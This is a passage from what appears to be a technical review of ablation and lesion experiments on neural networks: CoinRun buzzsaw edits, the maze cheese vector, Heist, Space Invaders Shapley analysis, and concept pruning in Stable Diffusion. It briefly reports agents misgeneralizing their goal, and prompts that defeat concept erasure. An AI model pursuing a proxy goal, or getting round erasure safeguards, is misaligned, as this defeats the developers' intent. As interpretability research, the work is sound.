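The buzzsaw edit raised the number of levels in which the agent died by buzzsaw from 37 to 1,276, a factor of about 34. This is strong evidence that the direction influenced the agent's policy as well as its value estimate, since the agent could only hit more buzzsaws if its policy had been using the direction.

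The edit also looks selective. Left-moving enemies killed the agent in 16 levels both before and after the edit, and the counts in the other two columns fell slightly, by amounts that chance can explain. But the original agent was so good that these columns contain very few deaths, so they would reveal only large harm. Even with the count unchanged at 16, the true death rate could have halved or doubled. The edited agent still avoided nearly all enemies, so any damage to that ability was small in absolute terms.

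An agent can also die only once per level, so a death by buzzsaw prevents any later death by enemy. The last row of the table shows this effect. With the buzzsaws invisible, the same unedited network died from everything else in only 0.15% of levels instead of 0.36%, because it died before it reached some of the enemies. Deaths by buzzsaw could also hide a little of the damage the buzzsaw edit did to other abilities, but the distortion would be small because only about 13% of the edited agent's levels ended at a buzzsaw.

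Hilton and colleagues report no control in which they projected out a random direction or the directions for walls or platforms. The two edits partly make up for this, because each serves as a control for the other. Removing the buzzsaw direction left deaths from left-moving enemies unchanged, and removing the enemy direction left deaths from buzzsaws practically unchanged, at 0.36%. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. If removing any active direction made the agent clumsy, both kinds of death should have risen under both edits.

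The enemy edit is harder to judge. It raised deaths from left-moving enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%, but deaths from right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. The second increase, from 12 levels to 97, is about eightfold and far too large to be chance. Hilton and colleagues nevertheless say neither edit had a statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. Their only comment on the discrepancy is that moving enemies can change direction.

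The comment suggests a reasonable explanation. An enemy walks left towards the agent, the agent fails to react, and the enemy turns around just before they collide. The game then records a right-moving enemy, although the agent's mistake was to miss a left-moving one. Such an agent will also be close to enemies more often, so it has more chances to be caught by one that turns.

But the direction might also have carried part of the signal for right-moving enemies. The two kinds look alike except for their white trails, which presumably let a network without memory tell which way an enemy is going. A channel that responds to an enemy's body as well as its trail would respond to both kinds to some degree. Logging which way each enemy was moving in the frames before a collision would show which explanation is right. If nearly all of the extra deaths involved an enemy that had just turned, the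 edit was as selective as the researchers claim.

The extra deaths are a side effect if the target concept was "enemy moving left", unless enemies that turn around explain them. If the target was "enemy", the deaths are part of the intended effect, and the edit was much weaker for one kind of enemy than for the other. People chose the label by looking at example frames, so the table can just as well be used to correct it.

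### How blind the agent became

The invisible buzzsaws make it possible to measure completeness. An agent cannot see something that isn't drawn, so the original network's 32.20% failure rate on this version of the game shows what total blindness to buzzsaws costs. It isn't 100%, because some levels presumably have no buzzsaws in the agent's way, and a blind agent will sometimes jump over one by luck. On a scale from the original agent to total blindness, the buzzsaw edit scores

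(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) ≈ 0.39

The edit therefore produced about 39% of the effect of full blindness. The agent still avoided most of the collisions that a blind agent would have had, although the rise from 0.37% to 12.76%, seen alone, could reasonably be taken to mean that it could no longer see buzzsaws.

The score only approximates the share of buzzsaws the agent missed. Suppose a level has two buzzsaws and each kills a blind agent 30% of the time, so the blind agent dies in 51% of such levels. If another agent notices each buzzsaw half of the time, each one kills it 15% of the time and it dies in about 28% of levels. Its score is then 54% rather than 50%. An agent that completely misses some buzzsaws can also get the same score as one that notices all of them but too late.

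The edited agent was almost certainly still responding to the buzzsaws' pixels. It did much better than the original network did with invisible buzzsaws, when that network failed 32.20% of levels. The original network had the same layout to go on, so the edited agent's remaining skill can't be explained by it having learned to jump where buzzsaws tend to appear, such as on long flat stretches.

Hilton and colleagues also conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws. Because the network has no shortcuts around layer 2b, these must pass through the 31 dimensions of the layer that the projection left intact. One candidate is a direction the researchers labelled "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform", which they found alongside "Buzzsaw obstacle" when they used NMF to extract 16 directions from the activations. They also believe that the network recognises objects by small configurations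 of pixels. A buzzsaw probably contains several such configurations, and different channels could detect different ones.

The researchers briefly tried repeating the edit to remove the remaining signals. They reached about 50% of full blindness, which would be a failure rate of roughly 16%, but could not go further without affecting the agent's other abilities. The remaining information about buzzsaws may therefore share channels or directions with information the agent needs for other purposes. If so, no set of units in this layer would pass both the selectivity and completeness tests. But a brief attempt with one method is weak evidence that no such set exists. A more systematic search, such as training a small classifier to find every direction that predicts a buzzsaw, might get further.

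Hilton and colleagues report no comparable baseline for left-moving enemies, from a version of the game in which these enemies were invisible, so we can't tell how complete the second edit was. The 4.69% failure rate would mean the edit was 94% complete if invisible left-moving enemies would kill the original agent in 5% of levels, but only 15% complete if they would kill it in 30%.

### Labels that fit only part of the time

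Calling the first edit "buzzsaw blindness" assumes that the direction was labeled correctly. Hilton later raised a problem with such labels in a comment on the LessWrong post *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021). A direction is labeled using the frames where it responds most strongly, and these can be unrepresentative. All of the examples for the "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform" feature contained buzzsaws, but during play the feature was often active for platforms without them.

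Hilton does not say that the buzzsaw edit removed this direction, and the analysis also produced a direction labelled simply "Buzzsaw obstacle". The failure table provides some evidence that the edit did not remove anything the agent needed for judging platforms. If it had, the agent would probably have fallen into the lava more often, but the last category, which should include such deaths, dropped from 0.08% to 0.05%.

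The network sometimes detected buzzsaws that were not there. In one frame, the grey-blue agent was crouching against a mottled background, and the value estimate dropped from 94% to 85% for a single time step because the network misidentified the agent as a buzzsaw. The error was too brief to affect how the agent played. It is consistent with the network responding to a small pattern of pixels that buzzsaws normally have, rather than to anything more like a person's concept of a buzzsaw. In ordinary levels, the pattern and actual buzzsaws nearly always appear together, so counting failures cannot show which of the two the network responds to.

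The coin feature's label is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour. The feature responded to coins, and coins raised the value estimate, but the agent appears to head for the end of the level rather than the coin. Jbkjr and Langosco trained a CoinRun agent in the usual way and then placed the coin at random in each level. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still dodging hazards competently, much as a maze agent in the same study kept going to the corner where its cheese had always been. The network that Hilton and colleagues had published did the same. Hilton agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but pointed out that the test used a slightly different version of CoinRun, without the speed display that the network had relied on in training.

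The agents may not be completely indifferent to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the paper version of the same project, counts how often an agent that ignored the coin would run into it by accident, a baseline much like the invisible buzzsaws. Even agents trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline predicts. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) examined another CoinRun agent trained with PPO and found that its internal state did not seem to represent the coin at all. Training runs may differ in this respect, since an agent doesn't need the coin as a cue in normal levels.

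Ablating a direction that represents an object may therefore barely affect an agent's performance if the agent doesn't need to detect that object in the test levels. If Hilton and colleagues had projected out the coin direction and counted completed levels, the agent would probably have kept running right and collected the coin anyway, so the failure rate would hardly have changed. The buzzsaw edit worked as a test because buzzsaws can be almost anywhere and an agent that doesn't detect them dies.

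### Why the features were easy to find

Hilton and colleagues started with an architecture used in an earlier system called IMPALA and made several changes that they hoped would make the network easier to interpret without reducing its performance much. Cutting the number of convolutional layers from 12 to five seemed to matter most. The features that identify objects were concentrated in layer 2b of the shallower network, whereas in the deeper one they were spread over several layers and mixed with features that were harder to interpret.

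One layer therefore held the object features partly because of how the researchers built the network, so the finding doesn't necessarily apply to other agents that play CoinRun. An agent with 12 convolutional layers and residual connections might dodge buzzsaws just as well, but removing one direction from one of its layers might have much less effect, because the information could take another path through the network.

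The number of training levels mattered too. The researchers trained more agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, two agents for each set size, and tested them on levels they had not played. Two researchers then separately examined the eight features that NMF found in each agent. They scored how consistently each feature focused on the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The last two columns of the table combine the four scores for each set size, one from each researcher for each agent.

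| Training levels | New levels completed (two agents) | Features judged interpretable, average | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61.8%, 64.1% | 20% | 4% to 53% |
| 300 | 67.0%, 67.6% | 13% | 6% to 23% |
| 1,000 | 74.9%, 73.5% | 14% | 10% to 21% |
| 3,000 | 89.9%, 90.4% | 35% | 24% to 45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5%, 97.4% | 68% | 54% to 90% |
| 30,000 | 98.7%, 98.9% | 85% | 75% to 90% |
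| 100,000 | 99.3%, 99.4% | 84% | 70% to 96% |

All of the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so the middle column shows how well they handled new ones. Cobbe and colleagues had earlier found the same trend. Their agents with the original IMPALA-style network completed 66.6% of new levels after training on 100 levels, and 98.3% after training on an unlimited number.

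As the number of training levels increased, interpretable features became common over roughly the same range in which the agents began to cope with new levels. Hilton and colleagues' "diversity hypothesis" is that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, if, and only if, its training data vary enough at that level of abstraction. A network trained on a few game levels can memorise them, which makes a general buzzsaw detector unnecessary. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly as the level went on, as if the network had learned how many steps were left, and the features focused on irrelevant background objects.

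The hypothesis would also explain why layer 2b was so much easier to interpret than its neighbours. CoinRun shuffles the positions of objects, and the network computes those positions in layer 2b. But the game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the features in earlier layers seem to be mostly memorised combinations of colours. The game's rules are also few and fixed, and the features in later layers seem to be hard-to-interpret mixtures of objects.

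The scores are much less reliable than the completion rates. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other judged 8.75%. The researchers were not supposed to know how many levels an agent had trained on, but could partly guess from how smooth its value estimate was. They also stopped scoring once the trend looked clear, which can exaggerate a trend. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge these flaws and call the scores primarily illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven.

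A common way to see what a unit responds to is to start from random noise and adjust the picture until the unit is as active as possible. For the CoinRun network, this produced only clouds of colour. To test whether a lack of visual variety was the cause, the researchers retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated images for its objects. The pictures did not improve, which counts against a simple version of their explanation. They suggest that an agent can still solve such a game with simple visual shortcuts, so that variety helps only if the task forces the network to deal with it.

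Hilton and colleagues report the blinding edits only for the agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels. It is unknown whether the same method could blind an agent trained on 100 levels. That agent also gets past the buzzsaws in the levels it trained on, but it may do so by remembering when to jump, and so might have no buzzsaw signal to remove.

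## Lesion experiments on other agents

Hilton and colleagues had a hypothesis about what the buzzsaw direction represented before they removed it, so they could predict which deaths would become more common. Other researchers have run sweeps, disabling one unit or group of units after another without a hypothesis about what each does, and recording how the agent's performance changes. A sweep can find units that nobody would have thought to test, but the researchers then have to work out what those units do.

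### Channels that follow the cheese

The experiment most similar to the CoinRun edit uses an agent from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined what happens inside the agent's network when the cheese is elsewhere, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

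The network has 15 convolutional layers. The researchers looked at a point about halfway through, where 128 channels of 16 by 16 positions hold 32,768 activations. They moved the cheese around and picked out, by eye, 11 channels whose high values moved with it.

Most of the tests use decision squares, where the paths to the cheese and to the top right corner diverge. In mazes that had such a square, the unedited agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. The maze is therefore a better test than CoinRun of whether an agent detects its goal object, because the CoinRun agent collects the coin just by running to the end of the level.

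If the 11 channels carry only the location of the cheese, swapping in their activations from another maze should change the agent's behavior only when the cheese is in a different place in that maze. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels influence where the agent goes, but the 11% suggests that they carry other information too.

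As a control, Mini and colleagues swapped 11 other channels chosen at random. This time they measured the average change in the agent's action probabilities over all the open squares of 30 mazes.

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that follow the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese increased the effect only for the channels that follow it, as the hypothesis predicts. But most of the change these channels caused, 0.88 out of 1.26 points, occurred even when the cheese stayed in the same place. The researchers suspect they picked channels with an unusually large effect on the agent's actions. It's also possible that the channels respond partly to the walls around the cheese.

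The researchers could steer the mouse by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, roughly nine times the value that real cheese produces there. The mouse then often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked best for places near the route to the top right corner.

The steering score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step along the direct route to the target. In 13 by 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647, and raising one activation in each of the 11 channels gave 0.695. Over a ten-step route, a score of 0.647 means a 1.3% chance of taking every step directly, and 0.695 means about double that, 2.6%.

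Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, and Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of finding cheese. This is plausible, but some of the gap may be due to the edits themselves. Real cheese produces a whole pattern of activations in the 11 channels, and raising a single value in each doesn't reproduce it.

Forcing a signal on also doesn't test whether the agent depends on it. In earlier work on the same agent, the researchers zeroed channel 55 in dozens of mazes. The mouse became slightly but reliably less drawn to the cheese, and nothing else about its behaviour seemed to change. The effect of zeroing channel 55 therefore appears selective but is far from complete, as one would expect if ten other channels carry much the same information. The direct counterpart to the buzzsaw edit would be to zero all 11 channels at once and compare the mouse's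 behaviour with its behaviour in a maze without cheese.

### Subtracting the cheese

A different edit had a much larger effect. With the mouse at its starting square, Mini and colleagues recorded the activations for a maze with its cheese, and again for the same maze without it. The difference is the "cheese vector":

*c* = *A*(maze with cheese) − *A*(maze without cheese)

They then subtracted *c* from the activations at every step the mouse took in that maze. At the starting square, this gave exactly the activations for the maze without cheese, so the mouse had to act as if there were no cheese. At other squares, the activations also depended on the mouse's position, so the subtraction was not guaranteed to have the same effect.

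Subtracting the cheese vector reduced the mouse's median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. The mouse became more likely to head for the corner, and hardly more likely to stand still or turn back, so it could still navigate. Adding random numbers of similar size to the activations made its movements incoherent, which shows that the cheese vector did more than disturb the network.

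Subtracting the vector seems to hide cheese at one location from the agent. Adding it had no effect, which suggests that it doesn't represent how much the agent wants cheese. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position. In some mazes, the edited agent behaved just as it did when the researchers deleted the cheese from the picture. In a few others it did not, so subtracting the vector doesn't hide the cheese perfectly.

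This comes much closer to blindness than the buzzsaw edit, which achieved about 39% of the effect of making buzzsaws invisible. But the task was easier, because the maze stays still in the frame and has only one piece of cheese. CoinRun's view moves with the agent, so a buzzsaw keeps changing position in the frame, and no fixed vector of this kind could hide it. The cheese vector's success shows that the cheese signal at this layer can be separated from the rest of the maze. It doesn't show that the signal is confined to a few units, because the vector covers all 128 channels.

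### An agent with several goals

The maze has only one object to find, but in Heist, another game from the same collection, an agent must collect up to three keys, in the order blue, green, red, to open the locks that guard a gem. Researchers later trained a network with five convolutional layers on Heist and looked for channels that represent particular objects. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all three keys and the gem, with different strengths. In the first layer, however, several individual channels could be used to distinguish a blue key, a red key or the gem from the other objects with more than 90% accuracy. As in the living-room generator, whether a concept has its own units depends on the layer.

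The researchers then built a maze with four arms, one object in each and no locks. The agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. When they added 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer, it went to the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 instead sent it to the red key 52% of the time. Every unit changed by the same amount, so no single unit was responsible for the switch.

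The researchers also set the activations to zero in the parts of the layer corresponding to three of the arms. The agent went to the fourth arm every time. When the researchers moved the objects around, the agent still avoided the three zeroed arms, whatever they contained, so zeroing had not ablated the objects themselves. The activations seem to have marked places worth visiting, and zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to remove the marks.

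If the blue key had always been in the same arm, the researchers could easily have concluded that they had made the agent blind to blue keys. An ablation of one object is therefore convincing only if the object's location varies independently of what the researchers remove. CoinRun meets this condition because its buzzsaws can be almost anywhere and the edit applies at every position. The Heist results come from a single network, mostly at one point in its training, so other agents with several goals may work differently.

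### Lesioning every neuron of a small network

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) chose a network small enough that they could lesion every part of it. It plays Space Invaders, an arcade game in which the player shoots at descending aliens and dodges their fire. A separate network compresses each frame into six numbers. The playing network receives the numbers for two frames, so it has 12 input neurons. It also has six output neurons, one for each possible action. It has 19 neurons and 51 connections in total. Each neuron produces a single number instead of a grid.

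The researchers evolved the network by repeatedly mutating and recombining the best players. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. It scored 175 when given random noise as input, so information from the screen added only about 160 points.

The researchers first lesioned one neuron at a time by cutting all its connections, and played 512 rounds of 16 games with each damaged network. Removing either of two input neurons, numbered −1 and −9, severely reduced the score. Removing most of the others made little difference, and two lesions raised the score. The researchers then cut each connection separately. Cutting the connection from neuron 0 to itself did the most damage, but removing neuron 0 with all eleven of its connections did no harm.

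The wiring explains this result. Neuron 0 is the output for taking no action. Input neuron −4 strongly activates it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 stays more active than the other outputs, and the agent sits still while aliens shoot at it. Cutting the connection from −4 as well restores normal play, because nothing then over-activates neuron 0. Removing neuron 0 entirely also cuts both connections.

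Neuroscientists call this pattern a paradoxical lesion effect, in which a second injury repairs the damage done by the first. The self-connection mainly cancelled an input that the network could do without, but a researcher who cut only that connection might wrongly conclude that it stored something essential for playing Space Invaders.

### Dividing the credit among units

To rank parts whose effects depend on each other, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Suppose that all the units start out disabled and a researcher restores them one by one in a random order. The Shapley value of unit *i* is the amount by which restoring it raises the score, averaged over all possible orders:

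γ*ᵢ* = (1/*n*!) Σ_*R* [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of units, and the sum runs over every order *R*. *S* is the set of units restored before *i* in that order, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only those units work.

For example, suppose that a network has two units, A and B, and that either is enough for the agent to dodge a hazard. The score is 1 if the agent dodges it and 0 if it doesn't. Removing either unit alone leaves the score at 1 because the other still works, so single lesions make both units look unimportant. Now suppose that the researcher removes both units and restores them one at a time. The first unit restored raises the score from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each unit comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its average contribution, which is its Shapley value, is (1 + 0)/2, or one half.

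Suppose instead that the agent needs both units. Whichever unit comes first adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each again has a Shapley value of one half.

| | Either unit is enough | Both units are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of removing B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each unit | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

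The Shapley value can therefore reveal a contribution that single lesions miss because of redundancy, but it can't show that redundancy was the reason. The interaction, in the last row of the table, can show this. Fakhar and Hilgetag calculate it by taking the value of the pair treated as one unit and subtracting the value of each unit when the other is lesioned. When either unit is enough, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which means that their functions overlap. When both are needed, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = +1.

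Even this small network has 2¹⁹ (524,288) possible sets of neurons and over two quadrillion possible sets of connections, so the researchers estimated the values from 1,000 random orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections. This involved about 70,000 different combinations of lesions in total.

Neuron 0 now ranked first, although removing it alone had done no harm. Cutting only the connection from −4 to neuron 0 was also harmless, but that connection had a large negative value because it froze the agent whenever the self-connection was missing. These two connections had by far the strongest positive interaction of any pair.

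Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions gave a biased ranking, but whether the ranking is wrong depends on its purpose. When a given neuron is restored in a random order, nine of the other 18 are still disabled on average, so the Shapley value mostly describes badly damaged networks. The single lesion correctly shows that the intact network doesn't need neuron 0. Lesioning combinations of neurons is important for checking completeness, because a backup route may become apparent only after other routes are disabled.

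### Removing groups from robot and control networks

Larger networks have too many combinations for this, so researchers have removed groups of units instead. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, studied a robot that guides a metal loop along a curved wire without touching it. They divided the second-to-last layer of its network into ten groups and removed one group at a time by setting its weights and biases to zero. They repeated this for five networks, each trained from scratch.

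They measured how each removal changed two of the network's outputs, sideways movement and rotation, on 24 images of wire. Only a few groups had a large effect, and each group pushed the outputs in one direction whatever the image showed. No removal left the network completely unable to produce an action. The 50 groups formed six clusters based on their effects, and every cluster included groups from at least four of the five networks. They take this as evidence that particular functions are localised in particular groups, and that the groups overlap enough for the network to withstand damage.

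The evidence for localisation is weak. If the units in a group have non-negative activations and feed the outputs through fixed weights, removing them will tend to push a given output the same way on most images. This would be true of almost any group, even one chosen at random. With only two outputs, there are also few ways for the effects to differ, so similar clusters could appear in every network without any specialisation. The clusters were not well separated, with a silhouette score of 0.309 on a scale from −1 to 1. Shuffling the units among the groups and repeating the analysis would show whether the original groups differ from random ones.

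Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, measured whether the damaged agents could still perform three tasks: swinging up and balancing a pole on a moving cart, balancing a pole that starts upright on a cart, and swinging up a pendulum without a cart. The networks had 400 units in their first hidden layer and 300 in the second. The researchers zeroed a block of adjacent units in one layer, then moved the block along by ten units and repeated the test. The blocks covered between 5% and 90% of the layer.

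| Task | Damage to the first layer | Damage to the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pole on a cart | performance fell steadily as blocks grew | small blocks already caused a sharp fall |
| Balance a pole on a cart | little effect up to about 50% of units | small blocks already caused a sharp fall |
| Swing up a pendulum | performance fell steadily as blocks grew | little effect up to about a third of units |

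Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing something up and the second how to control a cart. They trained a separate agent for each task, so the table's rows describe different networks, whereas both edits in the CoinRun experiment were made to the same network. The pattern looks like a double dissociation, but the differences could be due to the tasks or to chance in how each network turned out. Training several networks for each task would show whether the pattern is consistent.

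The effect of removing units also varied widely between blocks, which the average does not show. In the first layer of the network that swung up the pole on a cart, removing units 100 to 119 or 270 to 289 made the agent fail, while removing many other blocks of 20 had little effect. Some lesions improved performance. Since the order of units in these layers is arbitrary, a block of neighbours is effectively a random group. The sweep therefore provides the kind of control that the CoinRun experiment lacked. Because a few random groups can be far more harmful than the rest, one random control would not be enough to judge a targeted edit.

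### Finding out what a damaged unit was for

A drop in score does not show which concept a lesion removed, because an agent that no longer detects aliens may lose as many points as one that presses the wrong button. Fakhar and Hilgetag knew what neuron 0 did because it was an output they had already labelled "no action", but they could not tell what neuron −4 represented, since it was one of the six numbers into which the other network had compressed a frame. They point out that a similar problem arose in an earlier study in which researchers disabled the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time.

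An agent's behavior after a lesion can narrow down what the removed units did. After Meyes and colleagues removed units from the first layer of one agent, it swung the pole up, held it briefly, dropped it and started again. The agent therefore needed those units to keep the pole balanced, but not to swing it up. The units might have detected the pole's speed, set the cart's direction or done something with no everyday name. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a targeted test, such as changing the speed that the network receives while keeping everything else the same.

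Fakhar and Hilgetag also suggest calculating Shapley values for separate parts of the agent's behaviour. For the CoinRun agent, this could mean lesioning many combinations of the 32 channels in layer 2b and counting only deaths by buzzsaw. A channel that has a high Shapley value but no effect when removed alone would be a good candidate for the backup route that Hilton and colleagues could not fully remove. Researchers would still have to check that the channel detects buzzsaws, because removing a channel that the agent needs for jumping would also cause deaths by buzzsaw.

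## Pruning experiments on text-to-image diffusion models

Bau and colleagues found tree units in a GAN by looking through random pictures and labeling the trees with a segmentation network. Text-to-image models make such comparisons easier, because a researcher can request a cat in the style of Van Gogh, then an ordinary cat, and compare the activations. Most of this work is on concept erasure, which developers use to stop a model from drawing nudity or copying an artist without the expense of retraining it on filtered pictures. Many erasure methods adjust the weights by further training. Others prune the network by setting chosen weights to zero, and these are the most similar to the ablations in GANs and game-playing agents.

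### Where the prompt enters

Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5, whose denoising network contains 16 transformer blocks. In each block, self-attention first shares information between positions in the partly denoised image, cross-attention then adds information from the prompt to each position, and a feed-forward network finally processes each position separately.

The cross-attention step computes

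softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*

Separate weight matrices produce the queries *Q* from the picture and the keys *K* and values *V* from the words. Each key has length *d*. Softmax turns the comparisons between queries and keys into weights.

The feed-forward network has no direct access to the words. At each position it receives a list of activations *z*, into which cross-attention has already mixed the prompt's information, and computes

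*h* = σ(*W*₁*z*)
output = *W*₂*h*

Here *W*₁ and *W*₂ are weight matrices, and σ is a nonlinear function similar to the ReLU. Each number in *h* is the activation of one hidden unit. The same weights apply at every position, so a hidden unit corresponds to a channel in a GAN.

Editing the matrices for *K* and *V* changes the information passed from a word to the image. The network uses *W*₂ to process that information afterwards, so an edit to *W*₂ might still work when someone describes the concept in different words.

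### How ConceptPrune chooses weights

In *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024) deleted weights from *W*₂ in the feed-forward networks of Stable Diffusion 1.5, without retraining. To remove the style of Van Gogh, they wrote pairs of prompts for a range of common objects, such as "a cat in Van Gogh style" and "a cat". They ran both prompts in each pair from the same starting noise for 50 denoising steps and recorded the hidden activations.

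They then scored each weight with a formula from Wanda, a method for shrinking language models:

*S*[*i*, *j*] = |*W*₂[*i*, *j*]| × ‖*H*ⱼ‖

*H*ⱼ lists the activations of hidden unit *j* at every position and for every prompt in a set, and ‖*H*ⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A weight scores highly if it is large and its hidden unit is very active. Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores, since the network can probably do without them. Chavhan and colleagues looked for weights to delete among those with the highest scores.

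At each denoising step, the researchers calculated the scores once for the Van Gogh prompts and once for the plain ones. They selected a weight if its Van Gogh score was higher than its plain score and in the top *k*% of its row, which contains all the weights that feed one output. They then permanently set to zero every weight selected at any of the early steps, usually the first ten.

This table works through an invented row of four weights, with *k* at 50%.

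| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the weight | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Activity of its hidden unit, Van Gogh prompts | 6 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Activity of its hidden unit, plain prompts | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Van Gogh score | 3.0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Plain score | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Result | deleted | kept | kept | kept |

Weight 3 has the highest Van Gogh score, but it matters even more for plain prompts, so it stays. Weights 2 and 4 matter more for Van Gogh prompts than for plain ones, but they rank too low in the row to be pruned.

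The second test is quite weak. The weight has the same value in both scores, so the test only checks whether the hidden unit is more active for Van Gogh prompts. It also has no margin, so a unit whose activity rises from 8.0 to 8.1 passes. Some of the deleted weights may therefore matter almost as much for ordinary pictures as for Van Gogh's style.

Chavhan and colleagues call the selected weights "skilled neurons", but each is a single connection, so deleting one leaves its hidden unit active and connected to other outputs. For the concepts they examined, they selected 1% to 3% of the weights they considered for pruning, which they estimate is less than 0.12% of the whole model.

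Even when pruning changes only a small share of a model's weights, those weights may be spread widely through the network. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ConceptPrune changed about 990,000 weights across all 16 feed-forward networks in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove parachutes.

Masks from the first ten steps were usually enough to remove a concept, so Chavhan and colleagues suggest that styles and objects form early in denoising. However, the deleted weights stayed at zero for all 50 steps. Restoring them after step ten would show whether they help produce the concept early or whether the early steps are merely enough to identify them.

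### What ConceptPrune removed

Chavhan and colleagues tested the method on artists, nudity and objects. For each of five artists, they used 50 prompts that named a painting and its creator. For nudity, they used I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The original model produced nudity for 796 of them and the pruned model for 47. For objects, they erased each of ten classes and used an image classifier to label 500 pictures per class.

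The table compares ConceptPrune with two methods that change cross-attention or other weights without pruning. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) uses further training, and Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new cross-attention weights directly. CLIP is a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. The columns for ordinary captions show how well the models still generated everyday scenes after an artist's style was removed.

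| | Original | ESD | UCE | ConceptPrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score for the erased artist (lower is better) | 42.1 | 34.1 | 32.8 | 26.9 |
| CLIP score for ordinary captions (higher is better) | 31.3 | 30.7 | 31.3 | 29.9 |
| FID for ordinary captions (lower is better) | 14.5 | 15.9 | 15.7 | 16.9 |
| Reduction in nudity | – | 88% | 85.6% | 94.1% |
| Erased objects still recognised | not given | 12.5% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
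| Other objects still recognised | not given | 66.9% | 80.2% | 80.4% |

ConceptPrune removed the most in every test, so the deleted weights clearly influenced these concepts. After removing an artist, it preserved ordinary pictures slightly less well than ESD and UCE did. The object results are harder to judge without a figure for the original model, because 80.4% could be a large drop or no drop at all. The main text also reports no control in which the researchers deleted the same number of weights at random.

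Some side effects involved related concepts. Erasing the English springer, a breed of dog, also removed a few similar breeds. In another test, Chavhan and colleagues deleted "male" or "female" weights to reverse the gender of people in 35 professions. This worked about 87% of the time, but sometimes the person disappeared, apparently because the weights for "man" also carried part of the signal for "person".

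Li and colleagues later measured this kind of damage on Stable Diffusion 1.4. After ConceptPrune removed Van Gogh's style, the styles of five other artists were missing from 39.2% of the pictures that should have shown them, compared with 6.2% for the original model. Five everyday objects were missing from only 0.9%, compared with 0.7%. ConceptPrune therefore separated styles from objects much better than it separated one style from another. Tests using captions of everyday scenes could not have revealed the damage to other styles. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned ConceptPrune as carefully as its inventors would, but Chavhan and colleagues' own observation about dog breeds supports their finding.

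### Learning which weights to delete

ConceptPrune scores each weight separately, although the effect of deleting one weight can depend on which others have been deleted. In *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, Yang, Cao and Xu (2024) instead selected the weights jointly by training a mask.

The researchers first looked for "concept neurons" in Stable Diffusion 1.4, by which they meant whole channels at a given denoising step. They compared each channel's total activation in the original model with its activation in a version fine-tuned with ESD to erase the concept, and picked the five channels per layer whose activation fell most. Prompts designed to defeat the erasure made these channels active again, so ESD had reduced their activation without removing their ability to respond.

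Yang and colleagues decided against deleting the channels themselves, because a channel might also serve other concepts, or something general such as colour. They gave each weight in the convolutional and linear layers a dial, much like the dials in the GAN search:

*M* = 1/(1 + e^(−10*m*))

Each *m* starts at 1, so each *M* starts very close to 1 and the network is practically unchanged. The researchers multiplied every weight by its *M* and adjusted the dials to minimise

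E‖ε(*x*, *c*, *t*; θ ⊙ *M*) − *y*‖²

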